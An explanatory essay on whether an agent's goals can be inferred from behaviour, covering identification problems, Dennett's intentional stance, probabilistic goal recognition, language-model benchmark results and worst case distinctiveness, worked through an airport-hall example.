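# Can an agent's goals be inferred from its behaviour?

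## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal inference means trying to work out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, as long as it chooses between actions. Economists have studied a version of the problem since the 1930s. Computer scientists study it in goal recognition, where the observer picks a goal from a list, and in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer tries to reconstruct how much the agent values different outcomes. Philosophers disagree about what would make an answer correct. AI safety researchers also study the problem, because they want to know what a system is aiming at before they trust it with anything important.

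Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, describe a passenger who enters an airport hall at the bottom centre and walks to one of two boarding gates, moving one square at a time on a grid. Gate 1 is four steps up and two to the left, and Gate 2 is four steps up and two to the right, so fifteen different six-step routes lead to each. Keren and colleagues assume that the observer sees every step and that the passenger takes a shortest route. While the passenger walks straight up, both gates remain possible. The first step to the side shows which gate the passenger is heading for, and the passenger can take at most four steps before it. Keren and colleagues call this maximum the worst case distinctiveness of the hall.

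Suppose the passenger turns right. An observer who only wants to know which of the two gates the passenger is heading for now has the answer. This is a modest aim, because the observer started with a finite list of candidate goals and only had to rule one out. Another observer may want to know what the passenger values more generally, such as how much they care about saving a minute or whether they would make a detour for a coffee. Researchers usually frame this as finding the reward function that the agent maximises. A third observer may not care about the passenger's values and only want to predict what the passenger will do next month, after the airport has rebuilt the hall.

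People slide easily from one of these questions to another. It takes a little vocabulary to see why they shouldn't.

### Plans, policies and rewards

In the simplest sense, a goal is an end state the agent tries to reach, such as standing at Gate 2. More loosely, it is whatever the agent's choices serve. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal, and it is optimal if no other plan reaches that goal with less effort. Every step in the hall takes the same effort, so the optimal plans are the shortest routes.

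A policy is the rule that says what the agent does in each situation. It covers much more than a plan because it includes squares the passenger never visits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as a function from states to probabilities of actions, which allows for a passenger who turns right at a given square nine times out of ten. Knowing an agent's behaviour completely means knowing its policy, but an observer learns much less than that by watching an agent that always takes the same route.

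A reward function attaches a number to each step the agent can take, depending on where the agent stands, what it does and where it ends up. The agent tries to make the total over time as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. If R₀ is the reward for the opening step, R₁ for the next and so on, the total is

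R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Suppose a reward function gives ten points for the step onto Gate 2 and nothing for any other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A six-step walk then earns 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 points, while an eight-step walk earns about 4.8. Discounting therefore makes the passenger hurry, although the reward function gives no points for speed.

A different reward function replaces the prize at the gate with a toll that takes away one point for every step until the passenger stands at Gate 2. With the same discount factor, the six-step walk totals about −4.7 and the eight-step walk about −5.7. For every possible walk, the toll total equals 0.9 times the prize total, minus ten, so the two reward functions rank all walks in the same order, in this hall and in any rebuilt version of it. An observer can therefore know which gate the passenger is heading for, and predict the route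 around every future barrier, without knowing whether the passenger's reward function is the prize or the toll.

An observer can know where someone is going without knowing why, and so fail to predict what they will do when circumstances change. For example, two passengers always turn right to reach Gate 2, one to catch a flight and the other to visit a friend who works there. If the friend moves to Gate 1, an observer who knows only that both passengers go to Gate 2 will wrongly predict that the visitor will still go there.

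Even full knowledge of the reward function would not be enough to predict everything an agent does. If both gates carry the same ten points, an observer who knows this still can't tell which one the passenger will choose. The agent's beliefs matter too. Suppose the airport opens a side door, and one passenger believes that it leads to Gate 2 while another believes that it leads to the baggage hall. They have the same reward function and have walked identical routes so far, but they will go different ways at the door. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) treats this as a general problem in predicting agents. The same observations fit several world models, which are pictures the agent might have of how its actions bring about outcomes, and different world models can make different actions optimal.

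### Why more watching sometimes does not help

An observer can know too little in two different ways. One is to have seen too few cases, which more observation can fix. Suppose the passenger flies every week, sometimes from each gate, and the observer wants to know how often the passenger turns right. Three trips are too few for a good estimate, but three hundred are enough.

While the friend works at Gate 2, watching more trips can't show whether the passenger comes for the flight or for the friend, because both hypotheses predict the same walk every week. Economists call this an "identification problem". In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) split inference into two steps. The researcher first uses the observations to infer the probabilities that generated them, then uses those probabilities to infer the equations that describe how people behave. Koopmans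 located the identification problem in the second step. Something is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the assumptions.

Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but more data of the same kind do not reduce an identification problem. Stronger assumptions can help. If the observer assumes that nobody in the hall has friends at the gates, the flight is the only hypothesis left. A different kind of data can also help, such as one walk on a day when the friend is elsewhere. Making the assumption takes less work than collecting new data, but the assumption may be false.

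Skalse and colleagues apply the same idea to reward functions. Let f be the function that turns a reward function R into the data that an agent with that reward function would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of such data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. However, the observer usually wants the reward function in order to work out something else, such as the best route through next month's hall. Let g be the function that turns a reward function into that result. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) guarantees that g(R₁) = g(R₂). Prize and toll meet this condition for any question about routes, but flight and friend fail it once the friend can move.

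Economists were the first to take up this question, in their study of consumers. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938, hoping to study consumers through their choices instead of their hidden satisfactions, and so to free the subject "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) traces the theory from Samuelson to a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A shopper who buys basket A when basket B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B, and a strict preference if B is cheaper. According to the theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a set of purchases fits a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if these preferences never form a cycle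 that includes a strict preference. Buying A when B is cheaper and B when A is cheaper creates such a cycle, which refutes the hypothesis that the shopper maximises such a function. If the purchases contain no such cycle, more than one utility function fits them, because doubling all of a function's values doesn't change which purchases maximise it.

### Two readings of "has a goal"

So far we have assumed that the passenger's reward function exists and that the observer may or may not find it. Whether this assumption is right depends on what it means to have a goal.

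The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known answer that explains goals in terms of prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts two views of belief. On the first, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether the person has a virus, which is an internal fact that an outsider can make educated guesses about. On the second, it is like asking whether the person has style, and the answer depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Dennett wanted to keep something from each view, and he meant his account to cover desires and goals as well as beliefs.

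Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A chemist who predicts a reaction from the make-up of the ingredients takes the physical stance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock without knowing whether it contains springs or chips takes the design stance, assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. An observer who describes the bear this way can also predict something about how bears will behave as the climate changes.

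Dennett claims that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He himself raises the objection that this standard is far too low, using the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there, and the prediction that it will stay put comes true every time. Dennett answers that this description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

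But that answer seems to make goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can calculate every human movement from physics and so don't need the intentional stance. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares, yet fail to notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, a physicist could compute every footfall in the airport and still miss the real regularity that a barrier would have changed the route but not the destination. In Dennett's view, observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. I see no trick in this reply, though it commits him to a consequence that many people dislike.

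Dennett held that if two interpretations of an agent predict equally well, and better than all others, no further fact makes one of them the correct one. He thought this hardly ever matters with human beings, and borrowed a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded text is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings both make sense of it. The comparison doesn't help with prize and toll, because a simple formula connects them however long the text is. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment that interprets only a system's outward behaviour, starts from the premise that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

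On the rival view, a goal is a fact about the agent's internal workings, and behaviour is evidence of it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the split to two philosophers of the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour. David Lewis asked the same question about an interpreter who has all the physical facts about the person, including their brain. Chalmers adds a version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts about a neural network, namely its structure, weights (numbers set by training) and activity. He thinks distinguishing a system's goals from its beliefs is crucial for safety, because a system that represents a war as having happened is very different from one that has the war as its goal.

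Dennett distinguished a pattern in behaviour from a matching pattern in the brain that produces it. He considered the behavioural pattern beyond doubt. He accepted that the inner pattern might exist too, and saw good but not overwhelming reasons to look for it.

An observer has a different task on each reading. Suppose two delivery robots take the passenger's place. One robot's program adds ten points when it reaches Gate 2, the other's subtracts a point for every step until it gets there, and both search for the route with the highest total. On Dennett's reading, the observer has to find the description that best predicts the robots' behaviour, including in halls they have not yet entered. Once the observer has found it, there is no further fact about whether a robot is seeking a reward or avoiding a penalty. On the internal reading there is such a fact, which the observer can find in the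 code but not by watching the robots walk. Whether the passenger is heading for a flight or a friend is a real question on both readings, because the passenger would behave differently in the two cases if the friend moved. A neural network has no such line of code to look up, and Chalmers wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked broad and reliable techniques for identifying attitudes such as goals.

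Several philosophers take positions in between. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, a system has certain beliefs if an observer can interpret it as having them. The supplemented version adds background conditions, partly to avoid attributing beliefs to thermostats. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as at least good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. This claim is weaker than Dennett's, and it allows that the evidence could be misleading.

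Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that both readings face the problem of how finely to describe a goal. Their example is a mouse that runs towards cheese. It may want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or later, or just to stop being hungry. Each description adds or drops a condition, and the mouse's run may fit them all. Looking inside the mouse does not solve the problem, because the researcher must still decide which description matches an internal state. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. They criticise the measure proposed by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which builds on Dennett's idea that predictive success is what justifies talk of goals.

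The conclusion goes further than the example supports. How well a model fits is an objective matter, as Dennett insisted about his stance, even if someone had to choose the model. The mouse example does show that "the goal" has no definite meaning until the observer specifies the alternatives. "Gate 2", "Gate 2 before boarding closes" and "Gate 2 without passing the café" may all fit the same six steps. But if the only alternatives are Gate 1 and Gate 2, the passenger's first step to the side decides between them.

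## How does an observer tell which of several known goals an agent has?

The passenger's first step to the side shows which of the two gates they are heading for only if the observer can rely on them to take a shortest route. Real passengers drift, stop and walk around suitcases. The observer may also miss part of the walk, for example if a camera covers only half of the hall. Goal recognition researchers have developed methods that still give an answer under these conditions.

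To set up a goal recognition problem, the observer needs a model of the possible actions, a list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The model specifies where the agent starts and, for each action, when it is possible, what it changes and its cost. For the passenger, the model is a map of the hall with a cost of one for every step. The observed actions must be in order, but some of the actions in between may be missing. The answer is either a shorter list of goals or a probability for each goal.

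### From observed steps to probabilities

In most earlier work, researchers gave the observer a library of plans, often written by hand, and looked for a plan that matched the observations. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, which is software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner works out how a rational agent would pursue each candidate goal. A goal remains a candidate if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order.

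In one example, an agent will rearrange a tower of six lettered blocks to spell *year*, *yeast* or *tray*. The observer sees only three actions: the agent takes T off A, takes R off E, and later picks T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions to build. *Tray* is the only word with a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions, so it is the only goal left.

A single inefficient step can make this test reject the agent's actual goal. If the passenger steps back to pick up a glove, no shortest route to either gate contains that step, so the test rules out both gates. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* replaced the test with probabilities.

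For each goal, the planning program now finds the lowest-cost plan that contains all the observed actions in order, and the lowest-cost plan that does not. Let Δ be the first plan's cost minus the second's. Δ is positive if taking the observed actions would have added to the agent's cost of reaching the goal, and negative if avoiding them would have.

Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one. They set the odds that an agent with goal G produces the observations O at e^(−βΔ) to 1, where e is about 2.718 and the positive number β determines how strongly cost influences the agent. Since the probability of O and the probability of its absence add up to one, it follows that

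P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each goal is after watching the agent. For each goal, the observer multiplies the likelihood, which is the probability of the observations if the agent has that goal, by the prior, which is the probability the observer assigned to the goal before watching. The observer then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the final probabilities add up to one.

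In the airport hall, with β = 1 and equal priors, the observer sees the passenger step right from the entrance. A passenger bound for Gate 2 needs six steps with or without this move, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. A passenger bound for Gate 1 would have to come back, and so needs eight steps with the move and six without it. Δ is then 2 and the likelihood is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The probability of Gate 2 is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81. A second step to the right raises it to about 0.97. If the passenger instead walks four steps straight up from the entrance, the shortest route to either gate takes six steps with or without those moves, so both probabilities stay at 0.5.

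The earlier method would have ruled out Gate 1 at the first step to the right. A probability of 0.81 for Gate 2 allows for the possibility that the passenger was only avoiding a suitcase, but it depends on the β and the prior that the observer has to supply. With β = 3, the same step makes Gate 2 more than 99 per cent likely. With β = 1 and a prior of 0.9 for Gate 1, because nine passengers in ten go there, the step only raises the probability of Gate 2 from 0.1 to about 0.32.

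Because the formula also accounts for plans that avoid the observed actions, it can rank goals that the earlier method leaves tied. Suppose the airport adds a Gate 3 four steps straight ahead of the entrance, all three gates have equal priors, and the passenger takes one step up. All three gates have a shortest route that begins this way, so the earlier method keeps them all. But avoiding this step would add two steps to the route to Gate 3, while passengers bound for the other gates could start sideways without walking any further. Δ for Gate 3 is therefore −2, and its probability rises from a third to about 0.47.

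The formula is approximate because it considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind and ignores how many such plans there are. Of the fifteen shortest routes to Gate 2, five begin with a step to the right and only one begins with four steps up, yet the formula gives both beginnings a likelihood of 0.5. After four steps up, the error is the same for both gates, so it does no harm. It can distort the result where one goal has many more routes than another. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, and consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans with and without the observations are either unique or differ in cost.

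One demonstration of the method uses a grid of 11 by 11 squares with six possible destinations, where the agent takes a roundabout path to one of them. No optimal plan for any destination fits this path, so the earlier method would have rejected all six. The new method rates three destinations as most likely at first, and two after the seventh step. The agent's true destination is in neither group, and it becomes clearly the most likely only after the eleventh step.

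### Agents that know about the observer

So far the passenger has paid no attention to the observer, but an agent that knows it is being observed may want to help the observer identify its goal. Persiani and Hellström study this case in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, with a view to robots that work in teams with people. In legible planning, as they call it, the agent chooses the plan that best distinguishes its goal from the other candidates for the observer. A helpful passenger bound for Gate 2 would take both steps to the right at the start. This adds no steps to the route, and after those two steps the observer assigns Gate 2 a probability of 0.97.

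A passenger who wants to conceal the same goal can walk straight up for four steps, also without lengthening the route, and keep the observer's estimate at 0.5 for as long as the hall's worst case distinctiveness allows. A passenger willing to walk two extra steps can mislead the observer by stepping left first, after which the formula gives Gate 1 a probability of 0.81. The formula does not account for an agent that chooses its steps to influence what the observer infers. An observer who suspects concealment would have to model what the agent wants others to believe, and an agent that knew this could adapt in turn.

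### Recognising goals without so much planning

The planning program can take a long time to work out the costs. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding the goals with the smallest cost difference is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems.

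An observer with 20 candidate goals has to solve 40 planning problems. Ramírez and Geffner ran a blocks test of this size in 2010, with half of the agent's actions visible. A program that finds optimal plans averaged about 24 minutes per case, and the true goal was always among those it ranked highest. A program that stops at the first plan it finds took less than a minute, but the true goal was among those it ranked highest in only 54 per cent of cases.

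*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) avoids this repeated planning. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. Finding all landmarks is PSPACE-complete too, so the paper's program finds only a subset, which it can do quickly. It does this once for each candidate goal, then counts how many of the landmarks the agent has reached. In the paper's example, the agent is building RED, BED or SAD, and the observer sees it take E off A and put E on D. The agent has then reached 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so the program returns RED.

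Pereira and colleagues report that their method is comparable to earlier techniques in accuracy, often better, and runs much faster. But counting landmarks ignores how efficiently the agent moves towards each goal. The shortest routes to Gate 2 have only the entrance and the gate in common, so in the open hall a landmark count can't show which gate the passenger is heading for until they reach one. The method suits tasks such as building a tower, where the agent can't avoid certain intermediate stages.

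Meneguzzi and colleagues keep the cost difference but estimate it with linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum under constraints. Their program calculates how many times each action has to occur, but not in what order, so it finds a lower bound on the true cost without searching for a plan. It can also ignore a fixed share of the observations in case some are wrong. In one of their examples, an agent makes seven real moves and a faulty sensor reports an eighth. The program selects the wrong goal when it has to account for all eight, but allowing it to ignore one corrects the error.

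An observer can do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes GRNet, a network that learns from example plans to predict the goal from a partial sequence of actions. Such networks are fast and accurate, but they need training data from the same kind of problem, so a network trained to recognise which word an agent is spelling with blocks cannot recognise an agent's goals in an airport.

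### Recent tests

Researchers usually test recognisers, the programs that infer goals, on artificial problems. A planning program produces a plan for a goal, the researchers delete some of the actions, and the recogniser has to infer the goal from the rest. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) object that the standard datasets reflect the kinds of plans that one family of planning programs produces, although an agent could reach the same goal in other ways. They used a different program to generate five plans for each goal, and tested a landmark recogniser on all five. In one case, with half of the actions deleted, the recogniser identified the correct goal, a tower of blocks, from only one of the five plans.

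The effect was largest when the recogniser saw a tenth of the actions. On average, 57 per cent of the goals it named were correct if it had to succeed on at least one of five plans to pass, 31 per cent if it had to succeed on at least three, and 13 per cent if it had to succeed on all five. When it saw every action, the figure never fell below 93 per cent.

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the old data made the recogniser look better than it is. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because succeeding on five plans is harder than succeeding on one, whichever program made the plans. A recogniser with an independent 80 per cent chance on each plan would succeed on all five only about a third of the time. With a tenth of the actions visible, the recogniser's accuracy was 85 per cent on the old data, and on the new data it falls below that only if the recogniser has to succeed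 on three or more plans. This accuracy measure is also generous, since it counts every wrong goal the recogniser rejects as a correct answer. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that names a single wrong goal still scores 90 per cent. The experiment does show that, when most of the actions are missing, this one recogniser may find a goal from one plan and miss the same goal from another.

Gusmão and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise goals without special training, using problems from one of the older collections. They gave four models a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions, and asked them to score each goal. An answer counted as a hit if the true goal was among those with the highest score. The problems involved stacking blocks, tracking a student around a campus, delivering packages by truck and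 moving goods around a dock. There were 429 problems with a tenth of the actions visible and 163 with all of them visible. The table shows the percentage of hits and the average percentage of named goals that were correct.

| Recogniser | Hits, 10% of actions seen | Named goals correct, 10% seen | Hits, all actions seen | Named goals correct, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 39.4 | 98.8 | 89.1 |
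| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 27.6 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 14.9 | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 16.4 | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |

When evidence is scarce, GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, scores higher than the landmark program, but it had more chances to be right because it named almost five goals per problem on average, against the program's 1.3. When all actions are visible, the task is mostly a matter of working through the moves on paper and seeing which goal they achieve. GPT-4o couldn't do even this reliably. On the dock problems it named about two of seven candidates and was right a quarter of the time, roughly the same as choosing at random.

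Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge and fails to combine observations as they accumulate. The prompt may have caused some of the models' errors. It didn't mention that actions could be missing, and some models responded that the sequence was impossible. It also asked for the scores before the explanation. GPT-OSS may have done better because it worked through the moves before it answered. It generated about 7,800 tokens (fragments of words) per problem when all actions were visible, while GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, generated about 1,100. But generating more tokens isn't enough on its own, since Qwen generated more than twice as many as GPT-OSS and often returned no answer. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether models such as GPT-4o would improve if they reasoned before scoring.

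### What the observer has to know already

In all these tests the true goal is on the list, and Meneguzzi and colleagues include this in their definition of the problem. Outside the laboratory, the true goal may be missing from the list. Suppose the passenger is looking for a café two squares to the right of the entrance. After two steps the formula gives Gate 2 a probability of 0.97, because the two gates' probabilities must add up to 1. If the passenger then finds the café closed and walks back to the entrance, the likelihood of the whole walk is only about 0.02 for either gate. These low likelihoods would show an observer that neither gate explains the walk, but the final probabilities would not, because they return to 0.5 each.

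The observer also needs a correct model of the actions. If cleaners have blocked the squares above and to the left of the entrance, every passenger must step right first, so that step doesn't indicate the destination. An observer using the old map would still give Gate 2 a probability of 0.81. Ramírez and Geffner exclude such cases by assuming that the agent and observer both know the starting situation completely and that every action has a fixed, predictable effect.

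The agent must also be roughly efficient, and the observer needs some idea of how efficient. For a passenger who is killing time and doesn't care about distance, β should be close to zero. Every observation then has a likelihood of about 0.5 under every goal, and the probabilities hardly move from the priors. An observer who uses β = 3 for the same passenger will be almost certain which gate the passenger is heading for after one idle step to the side. Estimating both β and the goal from the same walk is harder, because a passenger who takes a detour may be careless or may be going somewhere else.

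## How long can an agent act before its goal must show?

A goal recogniser has to wait until someone starts walking, but the airport's managers can study the empty hall and work out the furthest any passenger could walk before an observer would be sure of the gate. That distance is the hall's worst case distinctiveness, or WCD. Keren and colleagues assume at first that agents act optimally, that the observer sees everything, and that every action has a fixed effect.

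### The longest path that fits two goals

A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for one candidate goal and also begins an optimal plan for another. Otherwise it is distinctive. If |π| stands for the number of actions in a path π, then

WCD = the largest |π| among all non-distinctive paths π

In the hall, the shortest routes to Gate 1 never go right, and the shortest routes to Gate 2 never go left. A path that could begin a shortest route to either gate can therefore only go up. The longest such path is four steps, so the hall's WCD is 4.

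An optimal agent's goal may be ambiguous at first, but once it becomes clear, it stays clear until the agent arrives. A non-distinctive path begins optimal plans for at least two different goals. Any initial part of that path also begins those plans, so it is non-distinctive too. A distinctive path therefore cannot become non-distinctive as the agent continues.

Once an optimal agent has taken more than WCD actions, its path fits at most one goal, because WCD is the length of the longest path that fits more than one. In the hall, the observer knows the agent's gate by the fifth step at the latest.

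The guarantee is that "at most one" goal remains, rather than exactly one, because an agent that breaks the assumptions may rule out every goal, like the passenger who stepped back for a glove. The result is worse if a passenger bound for Gate 2 first steps left to pick up a glove, because the only gate left on the list is then the wrong one.

The guarantee also applies only to an observer who crosses goals off a list. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) point out in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* that it fails for Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic method. With that method, a path can become ambiguous after it has been clear, as when the passenger turned back from the closed café.

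### An upper limit

Finding the WCD of a large setting takes some computation, but finding an upper limit takes much less. A non-distinctive path begins optimal plans for two goals, so it can't be longer than the shorter of those two plans. Whichever two goals they are, the nearer one is no farther away than the second-farthest goal on the whole list, so WCD can't exceed the length of an optimal plan for that second-farthest goal. Both gates in the hall are six steps away, so the limit is 6, which is two more than the true value.

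In other settings WCD reaches the limit. Suppose a straight corridor has two goals, three and five steps from the entrance. Each goal has only one optimal plan, and both plans start with the same three steps. Only the plan for the farther goal includes a fourth step. WCD is therefore 3, which is the limit because the second most expensive goal also has a cost of 3.

An agent heading for the nearer goal then reaches it before any of its actions shows where it was going. The observer finds out when the agent stops, but WCD doesn't count stopping as an action. In *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes*, Wayllace, Hou and colleagues describe a similar case on a grid, where a security service is watching a suspect with three possible targets. One target is four steps away and lies on the way to another, so the suspect can walk all four steps without the service being able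 to tell which of the two they are heading for.

### Computing the number

There may be far too many optimal plans to list them all for every goal and compare how they begin. Keren and colleagues shorten the search by using the fact that a distinctive path stays distinctive when it is extended. Their program starts from the empty path and adds one action at a time. For each new path, it uses a planner to find the cost of reaching each goal from there. A goal stays possible if that cost plus the cost so far equals the goal's optimal cost. If fewer than two goals stay possible, the program stops extending the path.

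In the hall, the program drops every path as soon as it contains a step to the side. It keeps only the empty path and the paths that go one to four steps straight up. The WCD is the length of the longest path it keeps, which is four steps. The method is still slow in large settings because the program must solve several planning problems for every path it considers.

A second method, which Keren and colleagues call "latest-split", needs only one planning problem for each pair of goals. For example, two passengers start at the entrance together, each bound for a different gate. They must move together until they split up, and from then on each walks alone. The planning program looks for the routes to both gates with the lowest total weight. A step alone has a weight of 1, and splitting up has a weight of 0. A step together would normally have a weight of 2, but the program reduces it to 2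 − ε, where ε is a small number.

If both passengers take shortest routes and share the first k steps, the total cost is 12 − kε. The lowest-cost plan therefore has the largest k, so the planning program keeps the two together for as long as their shortest routes allow. The number of steps they share in this plan is the WCD. In the hall they split after four steps up, so the total cost is 12 − 4ε and the WCD is 4.

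The discount must be small enough that neither passenger takes a detour to share steps with the other. If one of them takes one extra step, the total before the discount rises from 12 to 13. The two can share at most six steps, because the other passenger's route is only six steps long, so the discount lowers the total by at most 6ε. If 6ε is less than 1, it can't make up for the extra step. Keren and colleagues therefore keep ε below 1/6 in the airport example, and in general below 1 divided by the cost of the second most expensive goal.

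Too large a discount can produce the wrong WCD in a building with a different layout. Both gates are again six steps from the entrance, along separate passages, but a door now connects them, so that Gate 1 is one step from Gate 2. The true WCD is 0, since the first step shows which passage the passenger has chosen. With a discount of 1/5, however, the two imaginary passengers would walk to Gate 2 together and one would continue through the door to Gate 1. Their total would be 6 × 1.8 + 1 = 11.8, less than the 12 for the two shortest routes, so the program would report a WCD of 6. With any discount below 1/6, the total for the shared walk exceeds 12 and the program reports the correct WCD. A larger discount would also work in the open hall, because every detour there adds at least two steps, but a discount below 1/6 is safe for any layout with the gates at this distance.

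If there are more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for every pair (190 pairs for twenty goals) and takes the highest result. This is enough because a path that fits three goals also fits any two of them. Keren and colleagues compared the two methods on 710 problems. On average, latest-split was about 50 times faster at grid navigation and about twice as fast at planning deliveries.

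### Agents that waste steps

To allow for detours such as picking up a glove, the 2019 paper lets each agent follow any plan whose cost exceeds the optimal cost by no more than a given budget. A path is now non-distinctive if it begins permitted plans for two different goals. The earlier proof still works because it only requires each goal to have a definite set of permitted plans.

With a budget of two steps, a passenger may take up to eight steps to reach a gate. Keren and colleagues give the WCD of the hall as 6 in this case, and a short calculation confirms it. Suppose a passenger has taken L steps and now stands a steps from Gate 1 and b steps from Gate 2. Both gates are still possible only if

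L + a ≤ 8 and L + b ≤ 8

Adding these gives 2L + a + b ≤ 16. The gates are four steps apart, so a + b is at least 4 and L is at most 6. A passenger can use all six steps by stepping right, stepping back, and then walking four steps up. Either gate is then two steps away, so the whole walk takes eight steps.

Later in the same paper, Keren and colleagues write that WCD rises by two only if the budget is at least four steps. They have in mind a passenger bound for Gate 1 who walks to Gate 2 first and then crosses the hall, which takes ten steps. But the passenger can stay ambiguous in fewer steps. By the paper's own definition, a budget of two already raises WCD to 6, and a budget of four raises it to 8.

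Some passengers with a budget reveal their goal sooner. If the budget is two and the passenger starts with two steps to the right, the second step rules out Gate 1, because going there would now take ten steps in total, more than the budget allows. The observer must know the budget. If passengers waste more steps than the observer allows for, the observer can again rule out the correct gate.

### Steps the observer misses

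Even when an agent follows a shortest route, its goal can go unrecognised if the observer cannot see some of its actions. In one version of the hall in the 2019 paper, several squares have no sensor, including the one just to the right of the top of the centre line. If a passenger bound for Gate 2 walks four steps up and then one step right, the observer records only the four steps up, which fit both gates, so WCD is 5.

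A path now counts as non-distinctive if the record it leaves could also have come from an agent with another goal. This makes the hall asymmetrical. A passenger bound for Gate 1 can stay unrecognised for only four steps, because the square on the left has a sensor.

*Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) gives a more extreme example. A truck and two parcels are at one depot, and a third parcel is at a second depot. One delivery order requires the truck to take one parcel from the first depot to the second, and the other two parcels to a third depot. The other order requires it to take one parcel from the first depot to the third, and the parcel at the second depot to the first. If the observer can see every action, the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) is 1, because both orders may begin with loading the same parcel, but the next action shows which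 order the truck is following.

If a roof hides the loading and unloading, the observer sees only the truck. It drives from the first depot to the second and then to the third under both orders. Only a drive back to the first depot would distinguish the orders, and the first order doesn't require one. The driver can finish all eight actions of that order without the observer knowing which one it was, so WCD rises from 1 to 8.

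These figures assume that the observer can't tell an unseen action from no action. In the hall, an observer with a clock might do better. A passenger who walked without pausing and left no record at the fifth step must have gone right, since a step to the left would have set off a sensor.

A sensor can also be too coarse. In one of Keren and colleagues' versions of the hall, the sensor reports only the zone a passenger has entered, and passengers can almost reach their gate before anyone knows which one it is. In another example, an observer can hear a robot's gripper but can't see which blocks it moves, so the observer can only count the actions. The plan for one of the two goals takes three actions, so the WCD is 3.

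A noisy sensor may record a passenger who steps up on the right as being in either the right-hand zone or the central one. Keren and colleagues call a path non-distinctive if at least one of the records it might produce fits two goals. WCD is then the worst case over both the agent's choices and the sensor's errors. Improving a sensor can never raise WCD, so the value with full sight is a lower bound.

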